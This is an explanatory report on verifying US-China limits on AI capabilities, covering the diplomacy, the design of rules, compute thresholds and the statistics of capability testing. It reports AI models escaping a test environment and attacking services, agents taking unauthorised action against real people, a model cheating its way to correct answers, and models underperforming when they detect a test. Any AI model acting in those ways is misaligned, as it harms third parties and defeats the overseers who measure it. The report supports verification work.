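# Software for verifying US-China limits on AI capabilities

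## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and what would verification add?

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Engineers and policy researchers propose software that would do this for agreements on artificial intelligence. The software would test what an AI model can do, confirm which model a data centre is running, and report the result to a foreign government without handing over the model. The United States and China, as the two leading AI powers, are the obvious parties to such an arrangement. The software would check compliance with a capability rule, which is an agreement that either limits what an AI model may be able to do or sets conditions that must be met before anyone trains or uses a model with a given ability.

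As of early December 2026, the United States and China have published no agreed limits on AI capabilities. They have agreed in writing to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They have also made several statements about human control of AI, but only one side has given a detailed account of the most recent one.

### The talks so far

Official talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Later that year, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, and more than two years passed without another official dialogue. In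 *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called this gap remarkable given how many incidents the most advanced systems had caused in the meantime.

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 reopened the subject, though only the Chinese government put that in writing. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the same summit covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, soybeans and rare earths, but does not mention AI.

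American and Chinese teams first held the dialogue in September, alongside trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American team, said Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) compares these private talks with Trump's public position. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him at the White House and spoke of keeping AI development "always under human control".

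That state visit produced the nearest thing to a shared text. Each government published its own list of outcomes, and the lists almost match on AI. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", a next exchange in November 2026, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House listed the same items, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers. The White House stated that both sides had agreed to this term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz also noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what one side would have to tell the other.

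The accounts differ more on the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the third between Trump and Xi that year. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a digest of press reports, gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails. The one agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. On AI, it reports Xi saying that the two countries *should* coordinate against safety risks and make sure that AI stays under human control.

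A day later Bessent told an interviewer that an understanding on military AI was one of the main achievements of the trip (Reuters, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said both that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second wording covers only major operations, so an inspector would need to know which was meant. Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

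In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved when the leaders parted, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

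The published items on AI do not restrict what capabilities a model may have, how anyone may train it, or which models a data centre may run. The statements about human control, on nuclear weapons in 2024 and (by Bessent's account) on military action in 2026, concern how armed forces use AI, so a government could honour both and still build any model.

### Why verification became a practical question in 2026

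Much of the pressure for something stronger came from inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures from company employees on the day it came out. By August it had over 1,300, according to an assessment of the letter's case by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

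The letter rests on the claims that the companies are close to fully automating their research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. It gives little argument for any of them, so IFP looked for evidence and found the most for the first. The length of software task that models can complete was doubling roughly every seven months, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic estimated full automation by 2028. A simple forecast by the research organisation METR put 99% automation at 2032. However, independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in overall capability as of August. The evidence of danger included at least one real incident in July, when several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. But IFP judged that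 the second and third claims rest mostly on qualitative argument.

The signatories asked only for the means to slow down. "Pacing" is a vague word, and IFP proposed to define it conditionally. Governments would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, they would push it to move chips and staff towards applications or safety work. The usefulness of such a rule depends on how well someone can tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. A regulator might be able to do this within one country. For two rival countries, IFP recommended that Washington use the new dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on risk and prepare verification measures.

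Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a series of steps at the UN Security Council on 23 September, Roytburg reported. Countries would start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems for governments to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes US legislation to slow some development. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

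The waiting period gives a two- or three-month advantage to any competitor that does not observe it, and an American statute does not bind Chinese laboratories. If Chinese laboratories promised to wait too, American ones would want a way to check that they had.

### The cost of trusting a rival who cheats

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on that knowledge. Suppose a government would rather see both countries hold back than both race, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Let B be what it gains from mutual restraint, compared with racing. Let L be what it loses if it holds back while the other side secretly does not, and let p be the chance that this happens. Holding back is then worthwhile only if

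(1 − p) × B > p × L, which is the same as p < B / (B + L).

If the loss from secret cheating would be four times the gain from mutual restraint, the government should hold back only when it puts the chance of such cheating below one in five. The numbers are invented, but in general, the more a secret lead is worth, the more confident a government must be to hold back that the other side is complying.

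Verification can lower p directly if the checks are hard to fool. Checks that catch cheating early also lower L, because the honest side can resume racing before it falls far behind. So a system that reports within days may be worth more than a more accurate one that takes a year.

But evidence cannot create the gain from mutual restraint. If a government thinks it would do better in an open race, B is negative and even perfect inspection would not make the deal attractive. This could be true of the United States. In the same interview in which he praised the military understanding, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reported.

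### Two data centres

An American company might operate a data centre in Virginia, and a Chinese company one in Guizhou. Each holds thousands of AI chips, which are processors designed for the large amounts of arithmetic that AI models need. The chips are used mainly for *training*, which repeatedly adjusts a model using large amounts of data until it performs well, and *inference*, which runs the finished model to produce answers. The same chips can do either, so an inspector who walked through the Guizhou building and counted racks would learn very little about whether the company was complying with a rule.

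Training produces the *model weights*, the long list of numbers that makes up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so most companies guard theirs closely. Some developers instead release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back.

Suppose the two governments agree that each data centre may run only models that have passed a certain test. Other kinds of rule are possible, and some are much harder to check. When American inspectors check a data centre in Guizhou, the Chinese company is the *prover*, the party whose models and computers are being examined, and the American agency is the *verifier*, the party that demands evidence and checks it. In Virginia, an American company is the prover and a Chinese agency is the verifier. Each government therefore has to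 design checks that it would be willing to undergo.

The verifier also needs something definite to check. "China is keeping its word" is too loose. "The Guizhou data centre ran only approved models in March" is a *claim*, a precise statement that evidence can confirm or refute. A hardware engineering firm that builds such tools, Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives three examples:

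- these chips are doing only inference and no training;
- the model on these chips is a specific one that has passed certain tests;
- a training run is following agreed code and data.

The firm benefits from demand for its products, but it acknowledges that the list is provisional and that it needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most.

Inspectors can check the second of those claims largely by using a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a piece of data, 64 characters long in one common scheme. If a single number among the billions in a set of weights changes, the hash changes too, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. So the Chinese company could let testers examine its model in February and give the American inspectors a hash of the weights that passed. During March the inspectors would obtain a hash of the weights loaded on the chips in Guizhou.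 If the two hashes match, the inspectors know that the chips hold the model that passed the test, without having seen any of its weights.

This check is not enough on its own. The matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not that the February test was any good. If the company's own computers calculate the March hash, they could send the old answer while running something else. There may also be another building full of chips that the inspectors don't know about. Most of the difficulty in verifying AI is in closing these gaps without revealing secrets. Amodo wants the party being checked to be able to withhold its weights, its training and customer data, and unrelated details of its infrastructure. It also wants test questions to stay hidden. It expects the tools to be used alongside intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and audits, without relying on any one of these alone.

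Programmers use "verification" differently, to mean a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof would help with the inspectors' own tools, since a bug there could let a violation pass. But a forbidden model can run on software with no bugs, and a proof about one program doesn't show whether the operator in Guizhou is running that program.

Verification more closely resembles ordinary corporate compliance, and the United States already has some of that for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have all agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, evaluate their advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before release. Asia Society stresses that all of this is voluntary. Even a compulsory version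 would depend on a regulator's power to demand a company's records, take it to court and fine it for lying. An American verifier has no such power over a company in Guizhou, and the Chinese government, which would normally punish that company for false records, may have ordered them.

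## What must a capability rule say before software can check it?

Domestic law can forbid "unreasonable" risk and leave the courts to work out what that means. The US and China have no court to turn to, so they need to write the rule in terms that a measurement can decide, and to agree on the measurement before anyone has failed it. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on this together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how goals for governing AI can become "concrete, checkable claims".

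### From an aim to a claim

Suppose both governments want this: no model may give substantial help with a biological weapon. No program can measure "substantial help". A version that software could check might read as follows (the details are invented):

1. Testers recruit 200 volunteers who have taken no more than introductory biology. Half use the model and the web, half only the web. Each writes a plan for a laboratory task with a harmless microbe, and experts mark it pass or fail.
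2. A model breaks the limit if it raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points or more.
3. The testers receive the model without its safety filters, give it web search and programming tools, and have four weeks to improve its performance.
4. The rule covers every model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and every model derived from one.
5. Before anyone uses a covered model, its owner sends both governments the test result and a hash of the weights.

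By comparing hashes, a program can now check the claim that the Guizhou data centre ran only models that passed. But each line of the rule gives up part of the original aim.

Testers won't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the test uses a written plan for a safe task instead. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns that information alone may not get a low-skilled attacker far without a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore treats its threshold mainly as a reason to investigate further or add safeguards. A treaty limit based on this kind of test would block some models that pose little danger. It could also let a dangerous model through, because a trial with beginners reveals little about how much the model would help a trained virologist.

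Defining "substantial" as 20 percentage points sets a numerical threshold, which company policies mostly avoid. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 10% for numerical thresholds. The developer's biological limit was a sentence about "enabling an individual with only introductory biology experience". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tries to make such sentences measurable. It sets criteria for who may take part in a trial, which threats count, and what the model has to achieve, and it requires the extra help from the model to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

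Without work of this kind, a rule's wording is open to interpretation. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give "significant help" towards novel weapons if the wording of Anthropic's upper biological threshold is read literally. A treaty with that wording might put both countries in breach on the day they signed it, or let each decide for itself that it was not in breach. Anthropic's recent safety policy also no longer names in advance the tests that would show a model has crossed a threshold. That flexibility is workable for a company that judges its own models, but probably not for two governments that distrust each other.

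A numerical limit has to account for measurement error. If 30 of 100 volunteers pass a test without the model and 50 of 100 pass with it, the measured gain is 20 points, but the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. The rule has to specify whether the limit applies to the measured gain or to the bottom of that range, because that determines who bears the risk of a wrong measurement.

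A capability rule must specify the test conditions as well as the score, because the same model could comply under one protocol and violate the rule under another. One such condition is *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools or further training. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a test in which leading models came close to its danger threshold with little elicitation, and suggests that they might have passed it had the testers tried harder. A testing limit such as four weeks is therefore a guess about how much effort a future attacker will make.

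The list of covered models leaves out small ones, however dangerous, and does not address *scaffolding*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through long tasks. The reporting duty starts only when there is a result to report, so a developer that uses a new model internally and calls this "research" rather than "use" could put off both the test and the report for months.

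So a government could verify every line of this rule and still not know whether the rule prevents biological weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how such checks could work, warns of this problem. Even if inspectors can prove that a model used fewer than X operations in training, or scored below Y on a test, someone still has to show separately that X and Y address the danger. The study leaves that problem open, but suggests cautious limits where precise ones are impossible, with regular reviews as understanding improves.

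### Limits on test scores

The biological rule above is a limit on a test score. To check such a limit, inspectors need access to the model, a test whose questions the developer hasn't seen, and a way to tell whether the model that later runs is the one they tested.

A developer could appear to comply by training the model to do badly on the tested topics, then restoring the ability after the test with a little more training. The restored model would have a new hash, so inspectors would detect the change only if they also monitored what ran in the data centre. Or the developer could use several models together, each of which scores 19 points on its own. Some models also perform worse when they detect a test, so their scores can understate their ability.

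A limit on scores can also be checked only after a model exists, and by then its owner may have copied it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that once other states know about a dangerous model, its owner might never be able to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI. MIRI researchers have also drafted a full treaty for the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit training computation instead because nobody can confidently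 predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

### Limits on training computation

A developer can estimate the computation for a training run in advance with the approximation

C = 6ND.

Here N is the number of *parameters*, the numbers that make up the weights. D is the number of *tokens*, the word fragments that the model reads in training, and C is the number of arithmetic operations, which engineers call FLOP. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

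For a model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data,

C = 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵.

This model is legal under a limit of 10²⁶, and the developer could raise the training data to about 55 trillion tokens before reaching that limit. The result would be quite different under other limits. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the levels in European and American law, and Anthropic (2026) proposes another in a framework written mainly for the US federal government.

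| Source of the limit | Level | Effect | The example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties | Covered |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | Required a report | Not covered |
| Anthropic | 10²⁵, plus a test of the developer's revenue or spending | Would require testing and publication | Covered if the developer is large enough |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Would ban the training run | Banned, at 27 times the limit |

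Inspectors can gather evidence by counting the parameters in the weights and asking the developer to account for the tokens. They can also check the answer against the developer's hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip has a nominal speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption for a training run, 10,000 H100s would need about 79 days to train the example model. A run of that size needs a large building and a lot of power. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) defends training computation as a thing to verify in the near term because a large run is visible and produces evidence before the model is finished.

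But a model's ability can rise while its count of training operations hardly changes. Developers routinely train a finished model further to improve it at particular tasks, and this typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For the example model, that would be under 2.7 × 10²³ operations. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called *distillation*. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability, but its count leaves out the larger one's training.

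Better methods also weaken the limit. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, a run the size of the example would be enough to reach it after about 14 months at the slow rate, or under four months at the fast rate. Finally, a model can improve after training if its operator lets it reason for longer, or has it answer many times and keeps the best result. Ansari illustrates this with an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations in training if the model answers in one go, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it does much more work on each answer. None of the legal limits in the table counts that work.

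Lawmakers could correct the count. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest halving the limit for large models that developers build by enlarging smaller ones they have already trained, which saves between 20% and 76% of the computation. The limit for these models would be 5 × 10²⁵ in the United States and 5 × 10²⁴ in Europe. This seems sensible, but inspectors would need to know how the developer made the model, and a computation limit was attractive because nobody needed to know that.

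Advocates of strict limits mostly accept these points. Scher and colleagues set their ban at 10²⁴ operations, below the level of some models that already existed, and add a separate limit of 10²³ on further training of existing models. For the example model, that would cap additional training at about 0.4% of the original run. They would also restrict research into better methods and let a technical body change the limits as methods improve. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit prevents arguments about what words mean. But a fixed limit on training operations, unlike one on kilotons, in effect allows more capable models each year.

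According to Barnett, a limit on training computation works only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the limit remain harmless. Daley calls training computation a "warning indicator, not capability itself", and Ansari accepts it as a way to pick out models for closer examination but not as a complete system. That role seems the most defensible, because computation is a good way to decide which models must be tested and gives inspectors notice before a model exists. If computation were the only thing limited, the two governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and also ban much of AI research.

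### Rules about procedure

A rule can also prescribe steps, such as testing every model before deployment or running only approved models, without setting a ceiling on ability. These rules are popular with people who design agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four would require an authority to approve training in advance. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would have to report any run above 10²² operations before starting it, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. Procedural checks have some support in China as well. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong), a researcher at Tsinghua University calls for rigorous evaluation before release and for records that show which model ran and what it did.

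Anthropic's framework is a detailed example for domestic law. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research), publish a risk report at least every six months, and report serious incidents to the government within 15 days of discovering them. The rules would apply to Anthropic itself. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

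The evidence that a developer has followed a procedural rule is mostly records showing which weights the testers examined, when, with what result, and whether the same weights are now running. Software can check these records well because the work is largely matching hashes and dates. The weakness is in the procedure itself. A developer could pick an easy test or a lenient examiner. Anthropic's framework calls picking a lenient examiner "evaluator shopping" and suggests assigning examiners at random. If "deployment" means release to the public, a company could use a dangerous model internally indefinitely, including to build the next one. A government could also avoid the revenue and spending thresholds by dividing a project among several institutes, each too small to meet them.

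A duty to test also doesn't stop a developer from going ahead after a bad result. Anthropic lists ways to give an agency the power to block a model but leaves the choice to lawmakers. A bilateral agreement would have to specify what happens after a bad result, because otherwise both sides could comply fully while deploying models they knew were dangerous.

### Limits on use

The last option is to allow the model but forbid certain uses of it, such as cyberattacks or weapons design. By Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding is a rule of this kind, under which humans should be involved in military decisions. That wording could be met by an officer who spends two seconds approving each target a model proposes. The rule would need to specify what the officer must see, how long the decision must take, and whether the officer can realistically refuse.

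To check a limit on use, inspectors need to know what people asked a model and what it answered, or at least have a trustworthy classification of both. This check is far more intrusive than counting operations. It is also harder to complete, because the operator must account for every conversation to show that none was forbidden, while a single forbidden conversation is enough to prove a violation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this asymmetry among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements.

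Someone trying to evade the rule can split a forbidden project into questions that each look harmless, or move the work to a small group of chips. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes, which puts such work outside a system designed to watch thousands of chips. Ansari examined twenty methods for governing AI while it runs. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but none rated adequate against a capable state that operates the model itself, which is the opponent a US-China agreement has to plan for.

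### How much detail the evidence must hold

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, lists five rules that the two governments might agree on:

1. Keep the written reasoning of advanced models readable, so that people can monitor it. Do not build frontier models that reason in a form humans can't follow, or give such models high-stakes decisions or tools that act on the world.
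2. Report AI systems during and after training, including scaffolding, by handing an independent body a hash of each saved version.
3. Run only systems on an approved list, even inside the company. A standard set of tests could decide which systems get on it.
4. Forbid a list of uses, such as covert influence campaigns, fraud, and help with weapons of mass destruction for people without clearance.
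5. Hold regular summits to share safety research and update the standards.

Cankaya argues that verifying only totals, such as the computation in a training run or the share of a data centre's work that is training, would not be enough to police the first four. Suppose the Guizhou data centre reports that 90% of its computation went to inference and 10% to permitted training. Those figures would be the same whether the inference was used to answer homework questions or to plan cyberattacks, and whether or not the model was on the approved list. Even the split between training and inference can be misleading, since some modern training methods consist largely of inference, with the model producing answers and then learning from them.

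Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies each piece of work the chips do, down to each pass of data through a model. The hardest violation to detect would be an approved model doing forbidden work. A system that could catch this could also catch an unapproved model or a secret training run, so the governments could change the rules later without replacing the equipment.

This conflicts less than it seems to with the case for computation limits. If the rule is a ceiling on training computation, inspectors need a total they can trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that countries might ideally approve models on the basis of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe to build and use. They found that goal too hard to specify with current knowledge, so they used training computation as a stand-in.

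Baker and colleagues also treat identifying the work as the central task. They list rules on testing, safeguards, disclosure, military use and the sharing of models, and find that checking any of them mostly means establishing which models, data and code were used, then running whatever test the rule requires. Their study deals with work that occupies thousands of chips for months, where small errors don't matter much, whereas Cankaya wants a record that could expose a single forbidden job. Cankaya asks readers of the draft whether this is "trying too much".

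## Can testing show that a model stays below a limit?

A test can prove that a model is above a limit, but it can't prove in the same way that a model is below one, because a model that fails a task today may manage it next week with a better prompt, more time or further training. A result below the limit shows only that one group of testers, working for a fixed period, did not get the model to exceed it. How much this should reassure a government depends on how hard the testers tried and whether anyone was working against them.

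### From tasks to a score

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do. Hacking is a good example because a computer can check whether an attack worked, and because two government bodies, CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK (UK AISI), publish their methods for testing models' hacking ability.

Testers begin by choosing tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks, ranging from 18 that suit someone with a technical background but little security experience to eight that require ten or more years in the field. UK AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks for a model to break into. One, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The hardest tasks would matter most for a treaty, but they are also the scarcest.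 With only eight expert tasks, a single lucky solution raises the score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

Next the testers give the model tools and limit its attempts and tokens. UK AISI allows five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and 100 million tokens for a run on the range. The tools make the test hazardous. UK AISI disclosed that during a routine evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An inspection team would have to contain the model while measuring its capabilities.

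Testing also requires elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model from a Beijing company, gives an example. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and let the model reason for as long as it could. It ran a compressed version of the weights because that seemed to be the version Z.ai serves to its own users, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that the set-up wasn't weakening the model. It compared GLM-5.2 with American models whose system-level safeguards were switched off, so that refusals would not hide what they could do.

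Whether a model stays below a limit can depend on how the test is scored. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw, and it earns credit for partial progress. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI used the test on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32%, according to *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The top American models averaged about 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 would therefore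 have exceeded a treaty limit of 30% on the overall score but complied with a ban on only the most serious outcome.

### A score of 15% under a limit of 20%

The last step is to compare the score with the threshold. Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 20% on a test of 200 tasks, and a model solves 30 of them, which is 15%. The 200 tasks are a sample of all those the testers might have written, and another 200 would have given a slightly different score. The usual estimate of the standard error is

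√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.025.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 10% to 19.95%. If the treaty requires the whole interval to lie below 20%, the model passes by 0.05 percentage points. If the model had solved one more task, the top of the interval would be 20.5% and it would fail.

The model would also fail under the Wilson interval, another standard method for proportions, which runs from 10.7% to 20.6% for the same 30 solved tasks. So the two governments need to agree on the statistics as well as the limit before the test. The American standards agency NIST makes a similar but more general recommendation. Its guidance says evaluators should state explicitly which statistical model they use to analyse their results, according to NIST's list of publications.

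Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks. A model that solved 120 of 800 would have a range of 12.5% to 17.5% and would pass comfortably. UK AISI has released software that keeps testing where the result is uncertain and stops once the result is precise enough. A treaty could use such a tool to save effort, provided both sides fixed the stopping rule in advance so that a tester couldn't stop when the score suited them.

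Some limits would concern a single feat instead of a percentage. Suppose the rule is that no model may break through a simulated company network on its own. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs, and one success is enough to prove the ability. But a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so about a third of inspection teams that stopped at ten runs would have cleared it. They would need 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. UK AISI puts the price of a full run with GLM-5.2 at about $46, which makes 29 runs cost some $1,300. For a treaty inspection this is very cheap, and there is little excuse for small samples.

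Even when a test proves that a model has an ability, the result is easy to overstate. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route that its builders deliberately included. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the result that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has been given access, which is a much narrower claim than saying it can break into companies.

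### How far more effort can raise a score

The interval around 15% measures luck in the choice of tasks. It does not allow for weak elicitation, which can be the larger error.

Even small changes in the set-up affect scores. Z.ai supplies a short prompt for mathematics tests which tells GLM-5.2 to give an explanation, an answer and a level of confidence. CAISI found that scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt. A change of five points would put the model in the example exactly on its limit. CAISI also notes that its scores on a well-known software engineering test tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, scaffolding and token budgets. Its two reports of July 2026 put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and 24% on ExploitBench. Under a limit of 23%, the model would have complied in one report and breached the limit in the other, two weeks later.

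Further training can do far more. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base, on 14 August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that developers give a model after the long initial run. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the new model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's result. (Zhipu is Z.ai's older name.) Tests by Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

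Moonshot's models followed a similar course. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, as a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3. The July model was well behind the leading American models at hacking. In December UK AISI found that the new one matched Claude Mythos 5, a restricted-access Anthropic model, on a new set of cyber ranges, Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. That result rests on few runs. On one range Kimi succeeded in three of ten runs and Mythos in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, so the true rates could lie almost anywhere between 5% and 60%. But the improvement is hard to dismiss, because the new ranges were tougher than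 the July one and had basic defences such as live antivirus software.

It is debatable how much of this counts as elicitation, since further training can add a new ability as well as bring out a hidden one. The distinction matters less for a treaty than it seems. If a model passes in June and its owner can have one with twice the score by August without starting from scratch, the June result was a poor guide to what the owner could soon do. Testers with four weeks and a small budget will not reproduce what a whole company does in two months. UK AISI says that it did not pursue special elicitation or optimisation for the open models it tested, and that its results probably underestimate them slightly. Given the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, the underestimate may be more than slight.

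A treaty would also reverse developers' incentives. Today Z.ai wants its models to score well, so it publishes the best prompt and settings, and testers can check their set-up by trying to reproduce its results. Under a treaty, a developer whose model was close to the limit would want a low score. It would have no reason to share a prompt that raised the score, and testers could no longer rely on its published results to check their set-up.

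High scores also need checking, because a model can reach the answer without using the ability being tested. Irregular, a private security firm, reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests, the model ignored instructions and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). Z.ai guarded against this in one of its own tests by limiting the model to a short list of websites so that it could not look things up (Z.ai, *GLM-5.3* model card, 2026). A high score therefore proves an ability only once someone has read the record of how the model got it, though this is still much easier than proving that a model lacks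 an ability.

### Models that recognise a test, or hold back in one

So far the model itself has been doing its best, but some models do worse when they detect a test.

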